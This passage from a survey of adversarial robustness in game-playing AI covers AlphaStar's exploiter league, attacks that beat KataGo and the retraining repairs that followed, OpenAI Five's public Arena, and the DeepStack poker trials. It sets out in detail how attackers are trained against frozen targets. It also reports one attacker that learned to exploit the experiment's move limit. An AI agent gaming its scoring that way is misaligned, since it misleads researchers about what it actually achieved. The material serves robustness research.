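Rudolph and colleagues say their results support their hypothesis but do not prove it. They tested the original versions of PSRO and neural fictitious self-play, but dozens of later variants exist. They tuned only some settings, and the losing methods might have done better with values outside the range they searched. Preliminary runs also suggested that every method was still improving after ten million steps, so longer training might change the ranking. The results also call for caution because the researchers had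 predicted them and tuned the competing methods themselves, though they published their code and every run.

Even the best learned programs were far from perfect play. The team estimated the exploitability of its version of magnetic mirror descent at about 0.14 in Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe and 0.20 in 3×3 Abrupt Dark Hex. Exact regret minimization reaches about 0.001 or less in both games.

### AlphaStar's league

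DeepMind's AlphaStar, which Vinyals and colleagues described in 2019, was the best-known attempt to train for robustness in a game far too large for exact methods. In StarCraft II, two players gather resources, build armies and fight in real time, and each controls one of three races with different units. A league is a collection of learning programs and frozen copies of their past versions. AlphaStar's league had three kinds of learner:

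- **Main agents**, one for each race, were the programs the team intended to use. About a third of their games were against current main agents, half were against past versions of everyone in the league, with more games against the difficult ones, and the rest focused mainly on opponents they had forgotten how to beat.
- **Main exploiters** played only against the current main agents, looking for weaknesses.
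- **League exploiters** played against all past versions in the league, looking for weaknesses the whole league shared.

An exploiter had to find a winning strategy but did not need to play well in general. When it found one, the team added a frozen copy of it to the league, and the main agents had to learn to beat that copy. The team periodically reset the exploiters to a starting policy that imitated human players, so that they would look for new strategies. Training lasted 44 days and produced almost 900 frozen players.

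Vinyals and colleagues tested parts of this design in a smaller experiment with one map and one race. The table compares four ways of choosing practice opponents. Its last column gives the program's lowest win rate against any of its past versions, averaged over training.

| Practice opponents | Rating against test programs | Lowest win rate against a past version |
|---|---|---|
| Current version only | 1,519 | 46% |
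| All past versions equally | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past versions, hard ones more often | 1,273 | 70% |
| Half current version, half hard past versions | 1,540 | 71% |

Plain self-play produced a strong program that had forgotten how to beat some of its earlier versions. Practising against all past versions equally fixed most of the forgetting but made the program much weaker. A mixture of the two methods did well on both strength and forgetting.

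Adding main exploiters raised the rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. A player with a 284-point lead, the total gain here, normally wins about 84% of games. The team also compared whole leagues, letting each choose its best mixture of players, and the scores rose from 6% to 35% to 62%. The opponents in these tests came from the same training methods, so the scores measure how well each league beat the others, not how it would do against a new attacker.

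The main exploiters became less successful during the full training run, but this does not prove that the main agents had become harder to exploit, just as the falling earnings of Solly's attackers did not prove it for Solly. The finished programs were rated above 99.8% of ranked human players in anonymous online games, but Vinyals and colleagues note that these games did not directly measure exploitation under repeated play. The researcher Dave Churchill said that AlphaStar was still vulnerable to strategies it had not seen before (quoted in Garisto 2019, *Scientific American*).

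### Attacking the trained programs

In *FightLadder*'s Street Fighter experiments, attackers trained with PPO beat the best program from every training method. Ding's doctoral thesis, *Reinforcement Learning* (2026), includes these experiments and reports the results by method, averaged over three runs.

| How the target trained | Training steps, left-side player (millions) | Attacker's win rate, target on left | Target on right |
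|---|---|---|---|
| Against built-in opponents | not given | 99% | 99% |
| Two learners against each other | 46 | 96% | 91% |
| The same, one learning more slowly | 51 | 96% | 90% |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 | 100% | 95% |
| PSRO | 176 | 97% | 88% |
| League, as in AlphaStar | 647 | 94% | 94% |

The league used 14 times as much training as two learners playing each other, yet attackers beat its best program about as often as theirs. Most of the differences between methods are no larger than the variation between runs. Two-player training may have worked slightly better than practising only against built-in opponents, but none of these programs was hard to exploit.

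In a snapshot of the league's training that Ding describes, the current left-side main agent beat every opponent on the other side except the opposing main agent. But a new attacker that trained only against the league's best left-side program won 94% of its games. A league protects a program only against the strategies its exploiters find. Those exploiters divide their training among targets that keep changing, whereas an attacker trained after release can train against one fixed target for as long as it needs.

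Training against exploiters worked better in *Learning to Contest* (2026), which studies a group that shares a resource while one member tries to take more than its share. The others can contest its claims, but contesting wastes some of the resource. On a measure where lower is better and an unprotected group scores 6, groups trained against one fixed free-rider scored 1.90 to 2.24, and groups trained against a growing set of learned free-riders scored 1.20 to 1.51. The fixed free-rider always claimed the resource, so the group could not learn from it when contesting was worthwhile. This game is much simpler than Street Fighter, which may be why a modest set of exploiters covered more of an attacker's options.

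### Varied practice and search

Developers can also vary a system's practice without training exploiters. AlphaStar's starting policies imitated 971,000 recorded human games, and during later training the main agents sometimes received extra rewards for following build orders sampled from those games. In the smaller experiment, a program trained without any human data was rated 149, compared with 1,540 for the full method. Vinyals and colleagues explain that a learner is very unlikely to discover a complicated strategy by chance, because its first clumsy attempts lose. The main agents also improved against separate test opponents, each following a particular human strategy. This is evidence that the agents are robust to the ways people usually play, but an attacker may use other strategies.

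The poker agent in *AlphaExploitem* trained against scripted opponents and past versions of itself. Unlike the scripted opponents, the past versions remember earlier hands and adapt, so the agent gets some practice against opponents who change their behaviour.

Search during play can also protect a program, because looking ahead can reveal that a move its network rates highly turns out badly a few moves later. Rubin's card-playing program used search and lost less often to a standard attack than ByteRL did. But search usually relies on the same network to judge the positions it reaches, so if the network misjudges those positions too, looking further ahead may only confirm the mistake. The attacks on Go programs by Timbers and colleagues and by Wang and colleagues both succeeded against targets that used search. Later work on Go added adversarial training, in which the program practises against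 known attacks.

### Whether loops disappear at the top

If the strongest strategies in a game formed few loops, a program that kept improving would eventually become hard to exploit without special training. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) argue in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops* that games people enjoy have roughly this structure. They picture a game's strategies as a spinning top, whose height represents skill and whose width represents the number of strategies that beat one another in loops. The top is wide in the middle, where many styles of play counter one another, and narrow near perfect play, where the outcome depends almost entirely on skill.

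"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that games can contain enormous loops of strategies, each beating the next, at middling levels of skill. The proof uses Go programs that spell out identification numbers with their early moves. Once both players know the numbers, they look up in a shared table which of them should win, and the other loses on purpose. The table can contain any pattern of wins and losses, including one huge loop. By playing on only half the board, each player can send at least 1,000 binary digits before the result is settled, so Go contains a loop of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies. Nobody plays like this, and such programs would be weak. The proof therefore shows how complicated mediocre play can be, but not that the loops shrink among the strongest strategies.

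The evidence for the narrow end comes from samples of programs. For each game, Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 programs that searched to different depths, including some that tried to lose. They set aside the group that a Nash equilibrium would use as the highest level, then repeated the process with the remaining programs. In tic-tac-toe, Connect Four and other real games, the groups were largest in the middle and small near the top. In Blotto, a game from game theory in which players divide their forces among several battlefields, the groups kept growing as skill increased. *Navigating the Landscape of Multiplayer Games* (2020), which maps games by their structure, also places Hex, tic-tac-toe and Connect Four close together.

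This picture may explain why leagues can help and when a small one is enough. Czarnecki and colleagues started with the weakest programs in each sample and repeatedly replaced the oldest member of the training group with a program that beat the group on average. Small groups got stuck in cycles, but groups above a certain size, which varied by game, almost always reached the strongest programs. A learner that starts from human games or uses search should need fewer practice opponents, because there are fewer styles to cover at high skill levels.

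KataGo beats a novice, the novice beats the attacker, and the attacker beats KataGo. This loop is a serious problem for anyone reassured by the spinning-top model. In the model's simplest version, every strategy at a higher level beats every strategy at a lower one, so the loop could not exist if KataGo were near the top.

A defender of the model can answer that KataGo is not near the top. The hypothesis concerns strategies close to perfect play, and a program with such a weakness is not that close, however well it does against people. In the more careful version of the model, a higher group is only guaranteed to do at least as well as a lower group when each chooses its best mixture of strategies, so one member may still lose to a weaker player. These answers save the hypothesis but remove most of its practical value. Developers can see that a program beats every person and every earlier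 program, but they can't tell from this whether it has reached the level where loops become rare.

The samples are also a poor place to look for such attackers because Czarnecki and colleagues' programs were general players of different strengths, none trained to beat one particular opponent. Their Go sample used a 3×3 board. They recognised the risk of exploitation, noting that people had found exploits in OpenAI Five, a program for the team video game Dota 2, and that AlphaStar's exploiters had beaten its main agents. They concluded that loops may cause more trouble for learning programs than for people, because a program looking for any strategy that beats its current opponents may settle on one that is itself easy to exploit.

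## Attacks on superhuman Go programs and attempts to repair them

Researchers have attacked, repaired and re-attacked KataGo more thoroughly than any other superhuman game program in the exploitation literature. Anyone can train an attacker against a copy of it, and its developers publish both old and new versions. Wang and colleagues found two ways to beat it, and Tseng and colleagues then tested three kinds of repair. The repairs mostly stopped the old attacks, but newly trained attackers beat every repaired program.

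### The rules behind the attacks

In Go, neighbouring stones of one colour form a group, and the empty points next to a group are its liberties. A player who fills a group's last liberty captures the group and removes it from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty points is safe, because the opponent can't fill both at once. Players call a group dead if its owner can no longer save it from capture.

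The game ends when both players pass in a row. Each player scores one point for each of their stones on the board and each empty point surrounded only by their stones, and White gets 6.5 extra points for moving second. Human players agree on which stones are dead and remove them before counting. Under the computer rules in these experiments, the computer removes only stones trapped inside provably safe territory and counts all others, even dead ones. The superko rule forbids any move that recreates an earlier board position.

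### How the attacker learned

For any position, KataGo's neural network gives a probability for each possible move and an estimate of the chance of winning. KataGo's search uses these numbers to look ahead, and each position it examines counts as one visit. Without search, KataGo plays directly from the move probabilities. Wang and colleagues estimate that KataGo plays about as well as a top-100 European player without search and is superhuman with more than 128 visits per move.

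The attacker had the same basic design as KataGo but a much smaller network, with about 1 million parameters compared with KataGo's 47 million. It started from random settings, partly to encourage it to look for weaknesses instead of becoming a better all-round player. Tseng and colleagues later tried starting an attacker from KataGo's own network, and its win rate stayed flat for 50 million training steps. But against ByteRL, which plays a card game, the best starting point was a network trained to imitate ByteRL.

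Wang and colleagues trained the attacker by having it play against a frozen copy of KataGo. In self-play, a program learns from the moves of both sides, but the attacker learned only from its own, because it was meant to exploit KataGo rather than copy it.

The attacker also looked ahead differently. A Go program normally assumes that its opponent will choose moves as it would itself, which would have prepared the attacker for replies that KataGo never makes. Instead, whenever the attacker's search reached KataGo's turn, it ran KataGo's network on the position and picked a move at random according to the network's probabilities. If the network gave a 90% probability to moves that ignored a threat, the search followed those moves about 90% of the time, so it could favor a trap that a careful player would avoid.

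This method treats KataGo as if it played without search. A more accurate version ran a full KataGo search at each of KataGo's turns in the attacker's search, but this multiplied the attacker's computation by the number of visits KataGo used per move. The simpler version was good enough for most of the experiments, with the attacker using 600 visits per move. More visits did not help the attacker.

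The attacker first trained against older, weaker versions of KataGo and moved to stronger ones once it was winning more than half its games, or three-quarters in later stages. It also learned from lost games by predicting details such as which player would own each point at the end.

### The passing attack

The first successful attacker won 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo playing without search. Training the attacker took the equivalent of 20.4 days on one V100 graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo.

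The attacker secured one corner and left stones scattered in the areas KataGo controlled. A human player would call those stones dead and count the game as an easy win for KataGo. KataGo passed, the attacker passed too, and the game ended. Under the computer rules, the scattered stones stopped KataGo from scoring the empty points around them.

In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its final move, it always estimated its chance of winning at more than 99.5%. On average, it predicted a win by about 135 points when it was one move from losing by 86. The attacker's much smaller network predicted the results almost perfectly, so KataGo's mistake wasn't caused by a limit on what such networks can learn. Wang and colleagues suspect that the positions were too different from those in KataGo's self-play games.

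A little search was enough to stop this attack. The attacker won about 15% of games when KataGo used 8 visits per move and none when it used 32 or more. The team also wrote a rule that forbade KataGo to pass until its only remaining legal moves were inside its own provably safe territory. With this rule, KataGo beat the attacker in all 1,000 test games. The rule barely affected KataGo's ordinary play, since KataGo with the rule won 456 of 1,000 games against KataGo without it.

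But the rule created a new weakness. In a position called a seki, two opposing groups share their last liberties, and whoever plays there first loses their stones. A program that can't pass eventually has to play there. Another attacker learned to set up such positions and beat the version with the rule, though this attacker lost to the original program. The earlier 1,000 wins were all against one fixed attacker, so they didn't show that the rule would stop others.

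### The cyclic attack

The team then repeated the method against KataGo with the passing rule. The new attacker trained against 11 versions of KataGo in turn, all without search, and then against the strongest version as its search budget rose in steps to 131,072 visits.

At first, the attacker won by small tactical tricks with no clear pattern. About 40% of the way through its training, it learned to lure KataGo into building a large group with few liberties. This beat versions without search but almost never beat a version with 4,096 visits. Soon afterwards, the attacker settled on what Go researchers call a cyclic attack, in which the large group forms a closed ring.

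Pelrine, the team's Go expert, describes the attack in three steps. The attacker first places a small group that looks dead and lets KataGo surround it, so that KataGo's stones form a ring. The attacker then gradually surrounds the ring from outside. Finally, the attacker fills the last liberties and captures the ring.

In one analysed game, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90% before move 10. The attacker began placing its small group at move 20 and started surrounding KataGo's ring at about move 74. KataGo could have saved the ring until the attacker played move 189, and someone with only a few months' experience of Go might have seen how. In a typical loss, KataGo estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% for most of the game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

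| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

KataGo followed the passing rule in the first two rows. Without the rule, it lost slightly more often at 4,096 visits. The figure for 10 million visits comes from only 50 games, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 58% to 84%. Even 58% would be remarkable, because a search that large takes more than an hour per move on expensive home hardware.

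The cyclic attacker trained for 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of KataGo's total by Wang and colleagues' estimate. It played less than 2% as many training games as KataGo, but games against an opponent that searches deeply take a lot of compute. Halfway through training, at 7.6% of KataGo's total, it was winning 94% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues later estimated that KataGo's training used more compute, which lowers the attacker's share to 10%.

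### Beating other programs and losing to amateurs

Without further training, the attacker won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs. These win rates are low, but the best human players almost never beat either program. The attacker was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted the replies KataGo would make.

Pelrine did much better playing by hand. He won 14 of 15 games against a KataGo program on the KGS online server, and he beat KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move. He also beat the KGS program in games where it started with three, five and nine extra stones. A professional with nine extra stones would win almost every game against any opponent. The attack is therefore a general strategy that a person can learn and adapt without following an exact sequence of moves.

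The attacker's general play is poor. Wang and colleagues ran it on KGS for a month, where it played over 2,300 games against the public and reached a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's level. It may have lost some games because its search modelled its human opponents as KataGo. They doubt that a better model of its opponents would have helped much, because the attacker did not transfer well even between versions of KataGo.

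### Why more search is not enough

KataGo loses less often to the cyclic attack when it searches more. To see why, Pelrine's team took ten games that KataGo had lost at 1,600 visits, found the last position in each where it could still have won, and gave it larger search budgets there. KataGo found a winning move in two of the positions at 5,000 visits, five at 50,000 and eight at 500,000.

Those games came from an earlier attacker that had trained only against KataGo with up to 256 visits. The finished attacker had trained against much deeper searches and learned to set its traps further ahead. In a sample of 25 games from each group, KataGo made its decisive mistake about 6 moves before the capture at the lower search budget and about 8 moves before it at 10 million visits.

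The team also took five positions from games that KataGo lost at 1 million visits and had it search them with a billion visits. It still chose a losing move in all five. These positions were harder than average because KataGo had already made mistakes in them. A billion visits is about a hundred times what programs use even in computer tournaments, so faster hardware is unlikely to solve the problem soon.

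### Training on hand-made positions

In December 2022, KataGo's creator, David Wu, began a mild form of adversarial training by adding cyclic positions to the program's self-play. He spent hours choosing examples from the attacker's games, including pairs in which the same ring had different numbers of liberties. About 0.08% of self-play games then started from such positions.

By May 2023, the original cyclic attacker won 5.9% of 2,000 games against the newest large KataGo network without search and none of 400 games at 1,600 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker for another 1,155 GPU-days against the repaired versions. The retrained attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits and 7 of 40 at 100,000 visits. It still won by capturing a ring, but built the ring near the middle of one side instead of in a corner. The extra training lowered its win rate against the unrepaired KataGo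 from 97% to 56%.

Go players online found more variants, and Wu added those too, raising the share of such games to a few tenths of a percent. Tseng and colleagues tested two later networks, from December 2023 and May 2024. The table gives the results for all three repaired networks. The last column counts all the training each attacker inherited from earlier attackers.

| KataGo network | Attack | KataGo's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's training as share of KataGo's |
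|---|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |

In February 2024, Wu added positions from the attacks on the December 2023 network to the training data. By May, the cyclic attacker's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen from 65% to 3%, and the gift attacker's at 512 visits had fallen from 91% to zero in 200 games. Tseng and colleagues then trained the 2023 attacker further, producing a new one that builds a larger, longer ring. This took 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the compute used to train the May 2024 network, and the attacker was still improving when they stopped.

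### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues found the gift attack, which does not involve rings, by resuming training from an early version of the original attacker that had not yet learned to build them. They hoped to find a different attack.

The attacker sets up a position in which KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit. After the attacker captures them, KataGo needs to capture one stone in return, but the superko rule forbids this because it would recreate an earlier position. Because KataGo can't recapture immediately, one of the attacker's dead groups becomes safe, and KataGo loses a large area.

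KataGo trained under superko rules, and its network's input marks every move those rules forbid. One of its developers reported in a comment under *Beyond the Board* that the network's predictions in these positions did not change when he changed the superko rule. He explained that the same shape is fairly common in real games, where the rule almost never matters. The network has probably learned that the shape is harmless and misses the rare order of moves that makes it dangerous.

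The trap is only two or three moves deep, so search overcomes it more easily than it overcomes a cyclic attack. The attacker's win rate fell sharply when KataGo used more than 1,024 visits. Pelrine could copy the attack when KataGo used one visit but failed repeatedly at 256 and 512 visits.

During training, this attacker also learned to exploit the experiment's move limit. Games stopped after 900 moves, and the computer scored the unfinished board. The attacker began prolonging its games until about 59% of them reached the limit, possibly in positions that it would have lost if play had continued. The team fixed this by counting such games as worse than an ordinary loss. Researchers who looked only at the attacker's score could have mistaken this behaviour for a weakness in KataGo.

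### Nine rounds of attack and defence

Tseng and colleagues next tried to anticipate new attacks by training KataGo against an attacker that kept adapting. They began with the 2022 KataGo network and the original cyclic attacker. In each of nine rounds, they trained KataGo against the latest attacker, then trained that attacker further against the improved KataGo. KataGo played 18% of its training games against the attacker and the rest against itself, to preserve its general skill.

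The target quickly learned to win more than 95% of games against each attacker at 256 visits. With 16 or more visits, it also usually beat the attackers from all earlier rounds. It rarely won every game, though all these attackers played Go badly.

The last attacker still beat the final target in 59% of games at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. Its training, including the earlier rounds, used 26% as much compute as the target's. In principle, a tenth round could have stopped this attacker, so the team also trained two new ones that had never played the targets from the earlier rounds. One won 81% of games at 512 visits after using 5% of the target's training compute, and the other won 91% after using 9%. At 4,096 visits, their win rates fell to 4% and 5%.

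All of these were cyclic attacks, but they varied in the size of the ring, its place on the board and the stones inside it. One new attacker left many of its own stones open to immediate capture, then threatened to cut the target's ring. The target could have saved the ring by capturing any of several stones, but it connected the ring instead and lost it. The other new attacker began its games by passing several times.

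The ninth attacker beat the targets from all nine rounds, although the attackers in rounds five, six and eight had won few games at 16 or more visits. Those three attackers had probably settled on poor strategies. The original cyclic attacker had also made little progress for a few hundred GPU-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against deep search. A flat training curve therefore doesn't show that a target is safe.

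Training the attackers took 5,114 GPU-days, 18 times as much as training the target, which limited how many variants the target could train against. The target remained superhuman but lost some general skill, and the original KataGo beat it in 66% of games when both used 4,096 visits.

### A different architecture

The cyclic attack works against several strong Go programs, and the project website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, notes that they all use convolutional neural networks. These networks process the board in small neighbourhoods, combining them layer by layer. Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method for judging whether a group is safe, which fails on larger groups.

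To test this idea, Tseng and colleagues trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, a network that divides the board into small patches and can relate any patch directly to any other. The program learned entirely from self-play, with no games from KataGo. The team estimated that at 65,536 visits it played at about the level of the best human professionals or slightly above. It beat professionals in two of three games, and its one loss followed a difficult opening that had also troubled early versions of KataGo.

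The original cyclic attacker, which had never played this program, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits. After another 409 GPU-days of training, the attacker won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the program at that number of visits and found it the easiest of the team's targets to exploit.

The program's own training took only 563 GPU-days. The additional attack training used 73% as much compute, and the attacker's total was 467% of the program's. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that attackers can beat such programs with little compute. It is much better evidence about the cause of the weakness, because changing the type of network did not remove it.

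The team also constructed a position on an 11×11 board that Black should win. The transformer program with 512 visits estimated White's chance of winning at about 80%. When the team swapped one stone to break the ring, the estimate fell to 1.7%.

### Why the weakness persists

The transformer experiment rules out convolutional networks as the only cause, but network design could still be responsible. A much deeper transformer or another kind of network might judge rings correctly. Tseng and colleagues cite another team's hybrid of a convolutional network and a transformer, which was more robust on a set of cyclic positions but still vulnerable.

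Wang and colleagues looked inside KataGo's network for the source of the mistake. They broke the rings in various positions by changing as little as one stone, which barely affected the true state of the game. Many versions of KataGo evaluated the positions very differently before and after the change. In the 26th layer, a few groups of values changed strongly when the ring was broken. Adversarial training changed mostly the same groups, so it seems to affect the part of the network that misjudges rings, but it doesn't fix every misjudgment.

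Self-play is the most likely remaining cause, because all the vulnerable open-source programs learned that way. When a program plays only copies of itself, both players share the same weaknesses, so neither exploits them. But the evidence is mostly indirect. Nobody in these studies trained an equally strong Go program without self-play and attacked it in the same way, and Tseng and colleagues note that the weakness might come from deep learning more generally.

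Adding examples has not been enough, partly because the training lacks variety. According to the KataGo developer's comment, cyclic positions differ in the size of the ring, the number of liberties, the safety of the stones inside it and several other features, which combine into an enormous number of cases. The network's learning from ordinary fights doesn't carry over to rings, and an attacker needs only one case that the network still misjudges.

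People handle the variety of cyclic attacks by learning the general idea. Tseng and colleagues say that an amateur could defend against them virtually every time, usually by capturing the small group inside the ring before the attacker closes in. KataGo trained on many rings but still misjudged new ones. More examples might eventually cover enough cases, but the nine-round experiment suggests that finding them would take a lot of computation.

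The gift attack shows that the problem extends beyond rings. The shape it uses is common in ordinary games but rarely dangerous. Any system trained mostly on typical play may have similar gaps wherever an unusual detail reverses the right answer. Training against a wider range of opponents might expose more of these gaps. Tseng and colleagues suggest using policy-space response oracles, or letting the defending program keep learning while people attack it, but they tested neither.

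### What the repairs achieved

Stopping a known attacker took far less compute than training one. In the nine-round experiment, each defence took between 8 and 85 GPU-days, while training each attacker took between 238 and 1,195. Someone who runs a downloaded old attacker against a repaired KataGo will usually lose.

The repairs also made search more useful against attackers. Against the 2022 network, the attacker's win rate fell from 97% to 72% when KataGo's visits increased about 2,400-fold. Against the December 2023 network, a 16-fold increase cut the rate from 65% to 27%. The two new attackers in the nine-round experiment almost stopped winning after an eightfold increase. Extra search had less effect on the strongest attackers, and none of the repaired programs gained much from it compared with how fast a program improves against a copy of itself.

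The evidence on how much compute new attacks need is mixed. The original attacker, trained from scratch, needed about 750 GPU-days to win 65% of games at 4,096 visits. After the first repair, an attacker that had already learned the cyclic strategy needed another 1,155 GPU-days to win 47%. But an attacker trained further from that one needed only 293 more to win 75% against the May 2024 network, which had received 4.7 times as much adversarial training as the May 2023 network. Attackers can build on earlier attacks, so the next one may need much less compute than the first.

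Human players found some of the new attacks harder to copy. The cyclic strategy developed against the December 2023 network requires a very specific arrangement of stones, and Pelrine needed more than 20 attempts to beat that network with it at 512 visits. He beat the same network on his third attempt, at 4,096 visits, using the larger ring from the attack on the May 2024 network.

The newest KataGo network in these tests dates from May 2024. Tseng and colleagues did not attack a larger, stronger network released that month because their software would have needed more work to run it. KataGo's update log lists more strong networks in March and April 2026. The experiments don't show whether those networks have the same weaknesses. But retrained attackers beat all three repaired KataGo networks that the two teams tested, so a stronger rating alone is not a good reason to assume the current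 ones are safe.

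## Open play against human challengers

Developers can also look for weaknesses by letting people play a system for days or weeks. Open play tests whether anyone, champion or not, can find a trick that works repeatedly. A short match against champions is a poor way to test this because they get only a few games and mostly play them in the ordinary way. A system that beats them has shown skill, but it may still have a weakness that takes 50 games to find.

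In April 2019, OpenAI's program OpenAI Five beat OG, the world champions at the video game Dota 2, 2–0. In an interview that Irpan (2019) quotes on his blog, the OG player N0tail said his team could certainly win one game out of five, and that in 50 games they would "start winning very very reliably". OpenAI was about to let the public play against the program. Irpan predicted that somebody would find a trick to beat it, and that the number of challengers would matter more than their skill.

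In Dota 2, two teams of five players defend bases in opposite corners of a map. Each player controls one hero with special abilities. Computer-controlled soldiers called creeps march from each base towards the other, attacking enemies they meet, and towers guard the paths between the bases. A team wins by destroying the Ancient, a structure inside the enemy base.

### The one-on-one bot of 2017

OpenAI's first Dota 2 program played the game one-on-one, a format some tournaments also use, and learned mainly through self-play. OpenAI's *More on Dota 2* (2017) lists its results against professionals over five days that August. It beat Arteezy, a top player, 10–0, and Sumail, the top one-on-one player, 6–0. Sumail called it unbeatable. The program then beat the former world champion Dendi 2–0.

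An earlier version of OpenAI's bot had lost one of three games to a professional called Pajkatt. He bought a magic wand, an item that restores health, much earlier than usual, then lured the bot into fights and healed himself during them. The bot was generally very good at judging who would win a fight, but it had never played against anyone with an early wand. OpenAI then added the early wand to the purchases the bot practised with.

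OpenAI then set up the bot at The International, the annual championship, and visitors played more than 1,000 games in which they tried to beat it by any means possible. The methods that worked were of three kinds:

- **Pulling creeps.** The player got the bot's creeps to chase them as soon as the creeps appeared, and repeated this with each new wave. Eventually dozens of creeps were following the player around the map, and the bot's tower fell to gradual damage.
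- **Buying speed.** Two cheap items made the player much faster than the bot at the start of the game. The player used this to kill the bot once, then had to use the head start to kill it again.
- **Early spells.** Several strong players killed the bot at the start of the game by landing three to five damaging spells in quick succession, which takes a lot of skill.

The first method is the clearest example of a trick, because a player can win with it without beating the bot in a fight. The bot's ten straight wins against Arteezy had not revealed it. OpenAI thought it could fix all three weaknesses the way it had fixed the wand weakness, but that the five-player game would need a system able to cope with strange situations it had never seen.

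### OpenAI Five Arena

OpenAI Five, the program for the full five-player game, had a mixed record in 2018. OpenAI (2018) reported that in August the program won two of three games against a team of very strong players and lost the third after the audience deliberately picked bad heroes for it. It then lost to two professional teams at The International. OpenAI gave it eight times as much training, and by April 2019 it had beaten OG and three other professional teams without losing a game.

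*Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Berner, Brockman and colleagues, 2019) explains that beating the world champions showed that OpenAI Five was very skilled, but not that it could handle everything the human community might try. From April 18 to 21, OpenAI therefore ran the Arena, in which anyone could play against the program online.

The program played 7,257 games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. It lost 42, to 29 different teams. People abandoned 3,140 of the 7,215 games it won, often when they were losing and sometimes right after the two sides had chosen their heroes. Berner and colleagues counted these games as wins because the program never abandons a game, although a few players probably left for technical or personal reasons. If all the abandoned games are left out, the program lost 42 of 4,117 games, or about 1.0% instead of 0.6%.

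The program did not learn from these games. In a Reddit Q&A during the Arena, team member nadipity passed on a colleague's explanation that the developers had exported a frozen copy a few days earlier. According to the same answer, all the Arena games up to then amounted to less play than about a minute of training. The developers planned to watch the games the program lost for anything unusual.

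The first human win came after 459 games, six hours and nine minutes into the trial, according to GamesBeat's *OpenAI’s Dota 2 bot defeated 99.4% of players in public matches*. Alpha Red, a professional team from Thailand, won that game in 45 minutes, as ONE Esports reported. Only three teams had won by the 1,000th game, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*.

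The other 26 winning teams therefore got their first wins in the remaining 6,257 games, or about one new winning team every 240 games, compared with about one every 330 at the start. Players may have been learning from one another, or stronger teams may have arrived later, but the numbers are too small to separate these explanations.

### Could anyone repeat a win?

Players set up Reddit threads and Discord servers to share ways to beat the program, and some broadcast their games live. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's chief technology officer, told GamesBeat that the community had catalogued "every weakness" but that nobody had found the kind of easy exploit that works against hand-programmed bots.

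One team did find a repeatable method, which ONE Esports describes, and won ten games in a row. The players avoided large fights, which OpenAI Five usually won, and spread out to attack buildings in different parts of the map. They killed the program's creeps before the creeps could reach the human base, because buildings are much harder to damage when no enemy creeps are nearby. They used invisibility to escape ambushes, and to attack buildings and get away. OpenAI Five was also slow to defend its Ancient, so the players bought items that do extra damage to buildings and destroyed it quickly once it was exposed.

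Those ten wins were nearly a quarter of all the human wins. The other 28 winning teams shared 32 wins, so at least 24 of them won exactly once. GamesBeat reports that even teams with at least one win won only 24% of their games. A single win might come from an unusually good game or an unlucky moment for the program. The ten-game streak is much better evidence of a weakness, because one plan kept working against the same program.

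The method was probably hard for ordinary players to copy. GamesBeat counted 115 players who beat the program, and their average rating was 6,500, while 58% of players were rated below 3,000 according to OpenAI's 2017 figures. If the method had been as easy as pulling creeps, many more teams would probably have used it in the time left.

The developers already knew of some weak points. Hand-written rules decided which items the program bought. Brockman called these scripted parts "a clear weakness that won't change with training", though he thought the program could learn to deal with invisibility. One participant in the Reddit discussion said the program could not see the area covered by one damaging spell, so its heroes would walk in, take damage and walk out again. A developer agreed that the team had left some information out of what the program observed.

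The Arena also left out much of the game. OpenAI Five could play with only 17 of the 117 heroes, and the rules excluded items that let one player control several units. In a Reddit discussion that gwern started on the day of the OG match, one commenter argued that teams usually answer group attacks like the program's by sending fast heroes to attack undefended buildings, and that the 17 lacked the heroes best suited to this. The ten-win team used this kind of plan anyway. With the full set of heroes, more teams might have managed it.

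### Poker professionals against DeepStack and Libratus

Two programs for two-player no-limit hold'em played long trials against professionals at about the same time. The trials differed in how they let people look for weaknesses.

DeepStack recalculates its strategy at each decision instead of looking it up in a stored plan. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) recruited 33 professionals from 17 countries through the International Federation of Poker to play against it. Each had four weeks in late 2016 to play 3,000 hands online, and the top three who finished won 5,000, 2,500 and 1,250 Canadian dollars. DeepStack's policy stayed the same throughout, so any exploit a player found early would have kept working until the end.

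DeepStack won 492 milliblinds per hand over 44,852 hands, or 486 after a statistical correction that removes much of the luck. Only 11 players finished their 3,000 hands. They lost an average of 394 milliblinds per hand, and the best of them lost 70, a result that could have been luck. The players who dropped out must have lost about 740 per hand on average, roughly what they would have lost by folding every hand. As in the Arena, many losing players left, so few stayed long enough to study the program.

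Three thousand hands also gives challengers little time to find a poker bot's weakness. Moravčík and colleagues note that even 80,000 hands may not be enough to distinguish two players of considerably different skill. Someone who tries a new trick and wins 20 hands in a row can't tell whether the trick worked or the cards were good. In Dota 2, a player can see that a trick is working when creeps destroy the bot's tower. A poker trial therefore has to be much longer than a Dota 2 trial to give challengers the same chance of learning.

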